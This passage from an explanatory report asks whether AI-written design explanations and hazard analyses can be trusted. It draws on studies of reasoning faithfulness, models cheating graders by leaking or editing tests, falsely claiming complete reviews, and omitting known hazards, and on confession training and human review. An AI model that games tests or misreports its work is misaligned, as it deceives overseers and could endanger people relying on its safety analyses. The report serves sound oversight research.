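- **The exact path** used only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither path carries a one.

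The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15, the 1 carries over, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9. But when the researchers traced how the model computed the sum in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the one, but learned to add through whatever internal changes made its answers more accurate. A false explanation can therefore arise without any attempt to withhold the real one. Engineering textbooks contain standard reasons for narrow channels and thick walls, so a designer model could give a plausible reason for almost any shape.

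The example is a single sum done by a model from October 2024. The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

The same study also includes a case in which the reason the model gave had affected its answer. The model read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and suggested asking her about visual disturbances. It then explained that her symptoms suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Internal patterns associated with pre-eclampsia had been active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion changed to asking about loss of appetite, a sign of a different illness.

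### Models that reported their own workings correctly

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report how much weight they gave to different considerations. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice, such as between two flats. Each character had five random weights, for example a strong liking for high ceilings and a mild dislike of large rooms. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then worked out the models' weights from new choices, and separately asked the models to state them.

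The stated weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The original models, which had not seen the choices, scored 0.10 and about zero, so common sense can't explain the result. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers had not given them.

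A carmaker could similarly ask its designer model how heavily it weighed peak temperature, pressure loss and mass. At a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, so the answer would be weak evidence at best. It would also describe the model's general priorities rather than explain why the design has a particular narrow channel.

For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researchers inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a running model, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Because they knew what they had inserted, they could tell a correct report from an invented one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the insertion in about 20% of trials, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, and less capable models did much worse. A follow-up by Macar, Yang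 and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. In that experiment, a report of an insertion was good evidence that there had been one, while the absence of a report meant little. If the same holds for designs, a reviewer should take seriously any unusual reason the model reports, but should not assume that it has reported every such reason.

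Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) offers a possible reason why some of a model's reports about its own thinking are accurate and others are not. The researchers looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to use a particular word later. When they asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active before it answered. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude named rugby. In another test, they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The model therefore seems to use the same kind of pattern for reporting and for working through a problem in steps.

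However, these patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then called the language French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Its reports about the language were separate from the process that guided its writing.

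A model that generates designs might be divided in a similar way. If it compared two channel layouts step by step, it could perhaps report why it chose one. If it had simply learned from thousands of designs to draw channels in certain proportions, it might have no access to the reason and give a textbook one instead. This is a guess, since none of these experiments involved design. The research paper behind Anthropic's summary, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also describes the method as approximate. Its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, which could make "uneven coolant flow" harder to detect than "spider".

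### Reasoning that the model needs to write down

Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this the "necessity" condition and tests models only on hard problems for that reason. On an easy problem, the model may already have an answer and write a justification that didn't influence it.

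*Unspoken Hints* found that models often adopted a hint without comment when it simply gave an answer, but frequently referred to it in their reasoning when it gave the answer as an equation to solve. Presumably they had to write out the equation to use it.

Researchers can also test whether a model depends on its written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. Young cites a study of Claude models in which the effect varied substantially by task. The DeepSeek models that reached correct answers despite uncorrected errors in their reasoning evidently did not depend on every line of it.

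For the cooling plate, a reviewer should probably give more weight to the model's calculations than to its remarks about familiar features. Working out how coolant divides among 30 branching channels takes many steps, and the model would have to write them down or run a simulation. The model can put a standard radius on a corner without any written reasoning, so it may have come up with its reason for the radius afterwards.

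### False as history, true of the plate

The explanation about the mounting bolt is useful even if it had nothing to do with the model's choice. The extra metal strengthens the plate, and the engineer can confirm this by calculation or with a pressure test. Similarly, carrying the one is a valid way to check that 36 and 59 make 95, even if the model added them another way. A reviewer who threw out every unfaithful explanation would lose many correct statements about the design.

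It is dangerous to use the explanation to decide where to look for hazards. An FMEA based on the bolt would have rows for cracks, corrosion and overtightening. It might have no row for overheating in the cell above the channel, which could happen if a driver often uses fast chargers or a supplier changes the cells. It would also be more likely to omit the clogged channel, because an analyst who didn't know that the model had given this cell as little coolant as possible would have less reason to ask what happens when it gets none.

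The wrong reason can also cause trouble later. Suppose an engineer moves the bolt to another part of the plate. The narrow channel now seems unnecessary, so the engineer widens it. More coolant then flows through it and less reaches the hotter cells nearby, which the narrow channel had helped protect.

The engineer can test the two reasons by running the designer model again. In one set of runs, the engineer changes the load data to show the cell above the channel as the hottest instead of the coolest. In another, the engineer moves the bolt. If the channel widens when the data change but stays narrow when the bolt moves, the data were probably the real reason.

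This is the hint test applied to a design, but the results are harder to interpret than those from a quiz. The model may produce a different plate each time from the same inputs, so the engineer needs several runs of each version. A new plate may also have no channel in the same place, although the engineer could avoid this by fixing the layout and letting the model choose only the widths. If either reason alone would have been enough to make the channel narrow, it could stay narrow in both sets of runs. The engineer would then have to change the data and move the bolt together.

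### Designs from an optimiser

Some design software gives no explanation. An optimiser might start with a rough channel layout, make thousands of small changes, and keep those that lower the simulated peak temperature without exceeding a weight limit. At the end, it gives the engineer a shape and a score. A carmaker could then ask a language model to explain the shape and write the FMEA.

Here the language model did not design the plate, so it can only interpret the finished design unless it has the optimiser's records. Its interpretation may be good, but a reviewer could easily mistake a sentence such as "the channel narrows here to protect the bolt" for a designer's account of a decision. The language model should instead write "the narrowing also strengthens the area around the bolt", which claims only what a reviewer can confirm from the drawings.

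An optimiser is easier to check in one respect than a language model that designs the plate. Its goals, limits and load data are written down in full, and an engineer can remove one of them and run it again. If none of them covers debris in the coolant, the engineer knows that the optimiser did not shape any channel to resist clogging, whatever explanation a language model adds later.

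## Why a designer may leave out a known hazard, and an experiment in rewarding confession

A designer model might simulate the cooling plate with one channel blocked, find that a cell overheats, and still write an FMEA with no row for the blockage. Training that rewards approved designs can produce this omission even if the model has no intention to deceive.

### How a reward for approval becomes a reward for silence

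In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose the designer model earns one point for each practice plate that reviewers approve, and they approve 9 out of 10 plates when the FMEA doesn't mention a blocked channel, but 6 out of 10 when it does. FMEAs that leave out the blocked channel earn more points on average, so the model gradually writes more of them.

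The same reward also favours a model that never simulates a blocked channel, since it leaves out the row too and saves computing time.

Training can discourage honest admissions even if they don't affect the reward. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained small models to solve number puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. The reward applied to the whole response, so when a model failed and said so, training made the admission less likely along with the rest. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, the researchers shielded the admission from this penalty, and the models admitted failure an average of 19 percentage points more often.

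### Models that work for the grader

Most evidence that models exploit their graders comes from programming, where automatic tests often decide the score. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

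The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. The time horizon was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours (95% range 13 to 11,400) if METR left them out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

METR adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see. METR would worry more about a later model that cheated much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

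Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models hard programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems, in places such as the project's change history and other files on the computer. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but the models could not have known beforehand that the search would fail.

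*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested more directly whether a model acts on what it expects the grader to reward. The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement-learning run and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. The copies then worked on a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

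The late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and in 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the model had become much more sensitive during training to what the grader supposedly rewarded. The late version had already broken the promise in about 87% of runs before it saw any documents, so the documents about completion had not taught it to do so. Neither version had received safety training, and these figures do not describe the o3 that customers used.

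A designer model with this tendency might write a frank FMEA or a reassuring one, depending on which it expected to score better. Højmark and colleagues point out that tests in which the grader rewards the intended behaviour cannot distinguish such a model from an honest one.

### What models report about their own work

Exploiting a grader is different from leaving something out of a report, but several recent experiments measured both. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small programming tasks that each contained a contradiction. In one, the program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring capitals and punctuation, but one of the five tests required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. A model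 could pass them all only by changing the tests or adding an exception for that sentence.

Two Claude models never did either. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three models recognised the contradiction in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27%. That gap is the closest measured equivalent to an FMEA that omits a hazard the designer model has noticed.

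The instructions were partly to blame because they did not say whether the specification or the tests had priority. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving priority to the specification, all seven models they tried stopped cheating, with no cases in 280 attempts. But unclear instructions are a reason to mention the contradiction between the specification and the tests, and most reports did not mention it. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every file change had no statistically reliable effect on cheating.

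Sometimes the report contains the relevant information but presents it as a benefit. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In 291 of the 681 runs where a model exploited one, the model identified the shortcut and described it as a successful strategy. An FMEA could similarly note that a very narrow channel "increases coolant speed" without stating what happens if the channel clogs.

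Models' claims about how thoroughly they reviewed something are also unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and report how they had done it. Each collection was small enough for the models to read in full, and nobody pressured them or told them to hide anything. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file completely unread.

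In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the model claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as models that had opened every file. This is unsurprising, since they had read less. But someone who saw only the final reports couldn't have told the two groups apart. A statement in the FMEA that the designer model "considered every channel" therefore means little unless a record of the model's work confirms it.

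Some false reports probably come from ignorance. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified false claims in coding agents' work reports and found that 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, a model raised a service's default search limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings, but the search page still requested only 100. The model may have overlooked this rather than concealed it, and a reader couldn't tell which from the report.

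A direct question can sometimes separate the two cases. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes his own experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, these models often skipped the harder parts and then reported that they had finished. But when he asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically said at once that they had not.

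Greenblatt attributes this to training that rewards the appearance of success on tasks that are hard to grade, and he doubts that the models deliberately sabotage anything. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year on tasks like his. He expects it to last longer where checking is very difficult and experts often disagree, and judging whether a hazard analysis is complete is such a task. He is describing one person's experience with unusually hard tasks, but the models' answers to his question suggest that they can often report more than they volunteer.

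### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem with sellers, who often know more about a product's faults than buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are inside and may not lie, but can choose how much to reveal. If the seller labels the box "at least six", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Any seller with even one apple therefore gains by revealing the number.

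Paul Milgrom published the same result in 1981, and economists call it unravelling. For the cooling plate, it means that a reward for approval does not by itself lead to omissions. Suppose the reviewer knows that the designer model has simulated a blocked channel and can attach a result that anyone can rerun. If the FMEA omits the result, the reviewer should assume it is the worst possible one. The model would then do better by disclosing any other result, even a poor one.

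This argument fails if the designer model may not have run the simulation. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examined why company managers keep some information from shareholders, and allowed for the possibility that a manager doesn't have it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed the idea further. When outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has bad news or no information, managers disclose good results and withhold bad ones.

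A simple version shows how much a designer model could hide. The plate has a safety value between 0 and 1, such as the share of possible blockages it survives without overheating a cell. Before seeing any evidence, the reviewer considers all values equally likely. The designer model knows the value with probability *p*. If it does, it can prove the value or say nothing. Otherwise it has to say nothing, and it can't prove that it doesn't know. The reviewer rates the plate at its expected safety value, and the model does whatever gets the highest rating.

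An informed model will then stay silent whenever the value is below some cutoff *v*. The reviewer can meet silence in two situations:

- The model is uninformed. This has probability 1 − *p*, and the average safety value is ½.
- The model knows that the value is below *v*. This has probability *p*·*v*, and the average safety value is *v*/2.

The rating for a silent model is the average over both situations:

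[(1 − *p*)·½ + *p*·*v*·*v*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*·*v*]

A model whose plate is exactly at the cutoff gets the same rating whether it speaks or not, so this average must equal *v*. Multiplying out gives

*p*·*v*² + 2(1 − *p*)·*v* − (1 − *p*) = 0

The solution is *v* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Probability that the model knows the value (*p*) | It hides values below (*v*) | Probability that it knows and hides the value | Share of silences that hide a known value |
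|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

At *p* = 0.5, a plate that survives only a tenth of blockages gets a rating of 0.41, the same as an untested plate. The reviewer's ratings are right on average but far too high for the most dangerous plates.

A model that knows the answer more often hides a smaller range of values, but it also has more opportunities to hide one. Concealment is therefore slightly more common at *p* = 0.9 than at 0.5, and it becomes rare only when the model almost always knows the answer. More thorough simulation could at first increase the number of known hazards missing from FMEAs.

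### Where a designer model breaks the assumptions

The example assumes that the reviewer has thought of blocked channels. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness (2025)* shows that when one side is unaware of a relevant possibility, the better-informed side can gain by not mentioning it. A reviewer who has never considered debris in the coolant won't notice that the FMEA omits it, and so won't lower the rating. For the clogged channel, this outcome is worse than any in the table.

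For a hazard that the reviewer has thought of, the carmaker can bring *p* close to 1 by requiring a simulation with each channel blocked in turn. The model must also be unable to withhold results. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes traders who can hide poor returns by pretending to have a shorter trading record. A designer model that ran 40 simulations could likewise submit only the best 30. The carmaker can prevent this by having the simulation software keep a log that the model cannot edit.

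Grossman's sellers cannot lie, but more than half of the incomplete reviews in the file experiment contained a false claim of completeness. A log would expose a false claim about which simulations the model ran, but would not help with a sentence such as "no other hazards appeared significant", which nobody can verify.

Sellers also keep some results hidden when disclosure is costly, even when everyone knows that they are informed, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in its review of this research. For a designer model, the equivalent burden could be a longer document or another round of design work.

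A model does not necessarily calculate what to disclose, as a seller might. Training on approval could teach it to stay silent in the same cases without any calculation, but other training could make it more likely to disclose. The two Claude models that never cheated on the contradictory tests had the same opportunity to cheat as the others.

### A confession with its own reward

These calculations assume that the designer model gains from a good rating. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove this incentive for one part of a model's output. They trained GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write a separate report on its own conduct after answering.

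The model first does the task, and a grader scores the answer as usual. The model is then asked for a confession, in which it lists the explicit and implicit instructions it was supposed to follow, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. Another model judges the confession only for honesty. If the model cheated on the task and says so, the confession earns a high score and the score for the answer doesn't change.

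In a confession about the cooling plate, the designer model might write that it had to consider every channel but simulated blockages in only 4 of 30, that a cell overheated in one of those simulations, and that it left this result out of the FMEA. The FMEA would still be misleading, but a reviewer who read both documents would know about the hazard.

The method works only if admitting misbehaviour is the easiest way to earn a high score for the confession. It is reasonable to expect this when a log shows what the model did, because a cover story would have to match the log, but less reasonable when the judge is easy to persuade.

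The researchers tested whether the model would confess to making up facts, disobeying instructions, scheming (secretly working against the user's wishes) and exploiting graders. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

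Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, partly because the model already confessed often when asked. This fits Greenblatt's experience with asking directly. A carmaker could therefore get some of the benefit from an existing model just by asking it for a separate account of what it skipped.

Confessions fail mainly when the model does not know that it made a mistake, for example when it has invented a date and believes the date is correct. A model that has tampered with a test can describe what it did, since it has usually written the tampering code itself.

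### Later work on teaching models to admit failure

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) used a simpler method, training models on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. Half contained a false answer, and the model had to reply honestly when the user asked whether the answer was true. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), models trained this way also became more willing to admit hidden goals, although the exchanges had nothing to do with goals. The habit of admitting errors can evidently spread to new subjects, but such exchanges don't teach a model to recognise errors it previously couldn't.

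Both this method and OpenAI's change the weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, so training a designer model to confess could in theory make its plates worse. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter into a small set of additional weights, which the developer switches off while the model does its main task, so training the reporter cannot affect the designs.

Feng and colleagues tested what happens to a model's honesty when training doesn't reward it. They started with a small model that already reported many of its failures on the number puzzles, then repeated the same reinforcement learning from that model in 20 separate runs, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models were similarly good at the puzzles, solving between 34% and 49%, but they admitted failure anywhere from 26% to 90% of the time. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations,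 which altered only tiny rounding errors, could greatly change how often a model admitted failure.

Two versions of a designer model could therefore produce equally good plates but differ greatly in how candidly they describe them. A carmaker that has tested the honesty of one version should also test the next. The problem is not universal, since smaller experiments with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show such a large spread.

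In further experiments with programming tasks, Feng and colleagues rewarded the model directly for admitting failure. This increased or restored admissions as long as the model still made them occasionally. Once it had stopped making them, there were none to reward. A developer should therefore start rewarding admissions before training on approval has eliminated them.

The researchers also tried penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour on failed puzzles. This roughly halved the variation in honesty between training runs of the small model, but the model also solved somewhat fewer puzzles.

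### Ignorance remains

A separate reward for confession could remove a designer model's incentive to withhold information. In the cutoff example, a model that had a test value would then report it, however low. If the model reported no value, the reviewer would know that nobody had tested the plate for blockages and could ask for the test.

To get this benefit, the developer has to keep the two rewards separate, which is harder in use than in an experiment. A carmaker wants confessions so that it can reject dangerous plates. If the developer later trains the model on which plates customers accepted, each confession that led to a rejection will count against the model, and it will again have an incentive to leave out known hazards. To prevent this, the developer would have to leave those rejections out of the training data or correct for them.

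The judge must also be able to recognise dishonesty. It can check "I simulated four channels" against the log, but it has no record for checking "I know of no other hazards". If it gives full marks whenever it finds no contradiction, training will reward the second statement whether or not it is true. Separate rewards are therefore most promising for statements about what the designer model did, such as which simulations it ran and which results it left out.

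Even a perfect judge of honesty would give full marks to a model that never simulated a blocked channel, provided it admitted this. Feng and colleagues found that checking an answer and admitting it is wrong are separate steps. In one of their tasks, models rarely checked their answers properly until the researchers added examples of checking to the training. Rewarding honest confession encourages the admission but may not improve the checking. A developer would also have to reward the search for hazards, for instance by planting faults in practice designs and giving points for finding them. Those points would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

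An honest account of the work can still help a reviewer find a hazard that the model missed. For example, many engineers would ask about debris if they read "All simulations used clean coolant." But the model will write that sentence only if it recognises clean coolant as an assumption. If it doesn't, it can list every simulation it ran, state truthfully that it followed its instructions, and get full marks for its confession without mentioning debris.

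## Spot checks by human reviewers

A carmaker that can't count on the designer model to list every hazard will want a person to check the FMEA. Few engineers have time to examine all 200 rows properly, so a natural compromise is to check 20 random rows and approve the document if all 20 are correct.

### Twenty rows out of 200

Suppose that 4 of the 200 rows are wrong. The chance that the first of them is among the 180 unchecked rows is 180 in 200. If it is, the chance for the next is 179 in 199, and so on. The chance that the reviewer sees none of the four is

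(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 0.65

The FMEA would therefore pass this check about 65% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the four errors, the reviewer would have to check 105 rows, more than half the table.

A small sample is better at detecting widespread errors than isolated ones. If 26 rows were wrong, a sample of 20 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. Finding 20 correct rows is therefore good evidence that the model's errors aren't widespread, but weak evidence about any particular row. The sample could still miss a single row that relies on a leak sensor the pack doesn't have.

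These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every wrong row in the sample. That is realistic for a value the reviewer can look up, like the leak rate in the Idaho reactor chapter, but less so for a severity score. The reviewer could also check every row with a high severity score, but this check would miss any dangerous hazard that the model scored too low.

Sampling rows from a hazard analysis can't reveal an omission, because a reviewer can't pick a row that isn't there. Auditors who count stock have the same problem, so in addition to checking listed items against the shelves, they pick goods from the shelves and look for them on the list. An engineer could similarly pick 5 of the plate's 30 channels, work out how each could fail, and then look for the matching rows. If only one channel is narrow enough to clog, the engineer has a one in six chance of picking it, and must then still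 realize that debris could clog it.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

In a more thorough version, the reviewer lists the hazards of the whole plate before opening the FMEA, then uses the overlap between the two lists to estimate the total, as ecologists do with marked fish. If the reviewer lists 30 hazards and the model's list of 40 includes 24 of them, or 80%, the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The two lists together contain 46 hazards, so about four are on neither.

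If the reviewer and the model both assumed clean coolant, this estimate is too low, because hazards that both missed for the same reason don't affect the overlap. Obvious hazards also lower the estimate. Almost anyone would list a failed pump, so the overlap makes both searches look more thorough than they were.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tried the estimate on a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five staff analysed the service on the same day. One used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours and found 72 risks. The other spent two hours on structured "what if" questions and found 61. Fewer than half the risks on each list at least partly matched a risk on the other.

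The researchers counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that there were 190 risks in total, which would leave about 80 on neither list. Counting partial matches as full ones would lower the estimate to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to about 260.

Both groups also worked from the same task diagram, which covered only what the service controlled directly. Earlier investigations had suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations, but both lists largely omitted these risks. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood. One group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but left this off its final list because it did not fit the format.

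Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared incident reports with FMEAs that two hospital teams had separately written on the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of the nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure.

*Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) reports that each of these teams had listed about 50 failures, with only 17 in common. From these figures, the overlap method would have estimated almost 150 failures in total. The hospital would have learned that both lists were far from complete, but not that missed doses were among the failures left out.

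An estimate from overlap is therefore most useful when it is high. If the estimate is 80 missing hazards, the carmaker should keep looking, but an estimate of four could mean either that the search was thorough or that two people made the same assumption. An independent list also takes a lot of staff time. Westgard cites published healthcare studies in which one FMEA took, on average, eight people and eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 hours of staff time. One engineer working alone would need less time but would probably find fewer hazards.

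### Planting known hazards

The other way to test for omissions is to plant known hazards in the design. An engineer could make ten copies of the plate and add one hazard to each. One copy might have a channel narrower than the particles the coolant filter lets through, and another might have a seal next to a hot spot. The engineer confirms by calculation or simulation that each hazard is real, then asks the model for an FMEA of every copy.

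If the model reports eight of the ten, its observed detection rate is 80%, and the 40 hazards in its original FMEA again suggest a total of 50. But with only ten hazards tested, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97% (a 95% interval), which corresponds to a total of 41 to 90 hazards.

Even a reliable good score would be weak evidence that the model can find hazards nobody thought to plant. A bad score is still useful, because if the model misses a planted blockage, the engineer knows to examine every narrow channel without its help.

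Planted hazards could also help show whether a model omits hazards because it can't find them or because it has an incentive not to report them. The engineer could plant pairs of hazards that are equally hard to notice, one cheap to fix, such as a poor seal, and one expensive to fix, such as a badly placed channel. A model that reported the cheap problems and left out the expensive ones would probably have learned to avoid reporting bad news. The engineer should run this test in a new session, since a model that can still see its original design could find the planted hazard by comparing the two versions.

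### The competence shadow

A reviewer who has already read the FMEA can no longer write an independent list of hazards. Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the hazards that reviewers fail to consider because they started from a model's draft. He describes four mechanisms and gives each a factor for how much of the reviewer's ability to find further hazards it leaves.

Together, the four factors explain why a reviewer in his example finds 85% of hazards when working alone but ends up with 68% when starting from a draft that contains 65%. On a plate with 100 hazards, that draft misses 35. A reviewer unaffected by the draft would find 85% of those, or about 30, bringing the total to 95. The table applies the factors one after another.

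| Mechanism | Effect on the reviewer | Factor | Missing hazards found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shadow | None | 1 | 30 | 95 |
| Scope framing | Hazards outside the draft's categories are harder to think of | 0.8 | 24 | 89 |
| Attention allocation | Checking existing rows takes 70% of the effort | 0.3 | 7 | 72 |
| Confidence asymmetry | The reviewer drops some findings because the model did not list them | 0.7 | 5 | 70 |
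| Time compression | Managers cut the schedule from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6 | 3 | 68 |

As a formula, with one reviewer, the expected share of hazards found is

*q*ₘ + (1 − *q*ₘ) × *a* × *t* × *q*ₕ

Here *q*ₘ is the model's share (0.65), *q*ₕ is the reviewer's share when working alone (0.85), *t* is the time factor (0.6), and *a* is the product of the other three factors (0.168). The result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68.

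All of these parameters are Siddique's own estimates, and he calls for controlled studies to measure them. The attention factor matters most and is perhaps the least convincing. It assumes that a reviewer with 30% as much time to search finds 30% as many hazards, although people usually find the easiest ones first. Still, the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact values. To match the 85 hazards that the reviewer would find alone, the four factors together would have to preserve about two-thirds of the reviewer's ability, but in the example they preserve only a tenth.

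A better model would also help. Siddique says that the arrangement does no harm once the model finds at least 74% of the hazards by itself, but that figure appears to be a mistake, because his formula gives 84%.

He compares four ways of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The model writes the analysis and a person reviews it | 68% |
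| Independent analysis | People and the model work separately, then a lead analyst merges the lists | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | People find the hazards, and the model does the formatting and cross-checks against standards | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | A person writes the analysis first, then the model looks for gaps | 90% |

The figures are not directly comparable because the 88% for independent analysis is based on three human analysts, while the 68% for serial dependency is based on one. With three reviewers, serial dependency would reach 73%. The formula for independent analysis also includes an allowance for hazards that everybody misses, and the other formulas do not.

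The 90% for human-initiated exploration starts from the 85 hazards that the person finds alone. The model then adds about five of the remaining 15, since the person's list narrows its search and the person rejects some of its suggestions. Siddique says time pressure still affects the person's part, but his calculation leaves it out. If managers cut the person's time as much as in the serial example, the person would find 51 hazards and the model would add about 16, for a total of 67% and no advantage over serial dependency.

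Working in the right order may therefore achieve little if the carmaker uses the model as a reason to shorten the schedule. The calculation also assumes that people search just as hard when they know a model will look for gaps afterwards, which may not be true.

### Experiments with reviewers

Anchoring is the pull of a first estimate on later judgements. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Siddique cites research that traces automation bias to how attention works rather than to carelessness, which suggests that telling reviewers to be careful won't be enough. He also cites a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

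Code review is a closer parallel to reviewing an FMEA. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems, ranging from misleading comments to logic errors, in 12 small programs. They had 29 developers write reviews, some starting from nothing, some from GPT-4's list of problems, and some from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers falsely presented as automatically generated.

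GPT-4's lists contained an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers who started from these lists reported a median of 50%, the same as those who started without them. The developers with lists kept 89% of GPT-4's points and mostly stayed on the lines it had flagged. Together they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the unaided developers. They reported more problems, but the additional ones were mostly minor. The lists saved no time and did not make the developers more confident.

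This experiment supports part of Siddique's theory. Unaided developers found half the problems, so without anchoring, developers aided by GPT-4 might have found half of those it missed, adding 29 percentage points for a total of 71%. They added about 8 points, just over a quarter of that. Siddique's example assumes 17% before time pressure. The comparison is rough because it mixes an average with a median and because the problems GPT-4 missed may have been hard for people too.

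However, the developers with a list did no worse than those without one, whereas Siddique's example predicts that they would do much worse. The experiment was also too small to settle the question, since its main estimate is compatible with the list halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted problem. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better list could change the result. Developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted problem, but they did not save time either, because they still had to check each point against the code.

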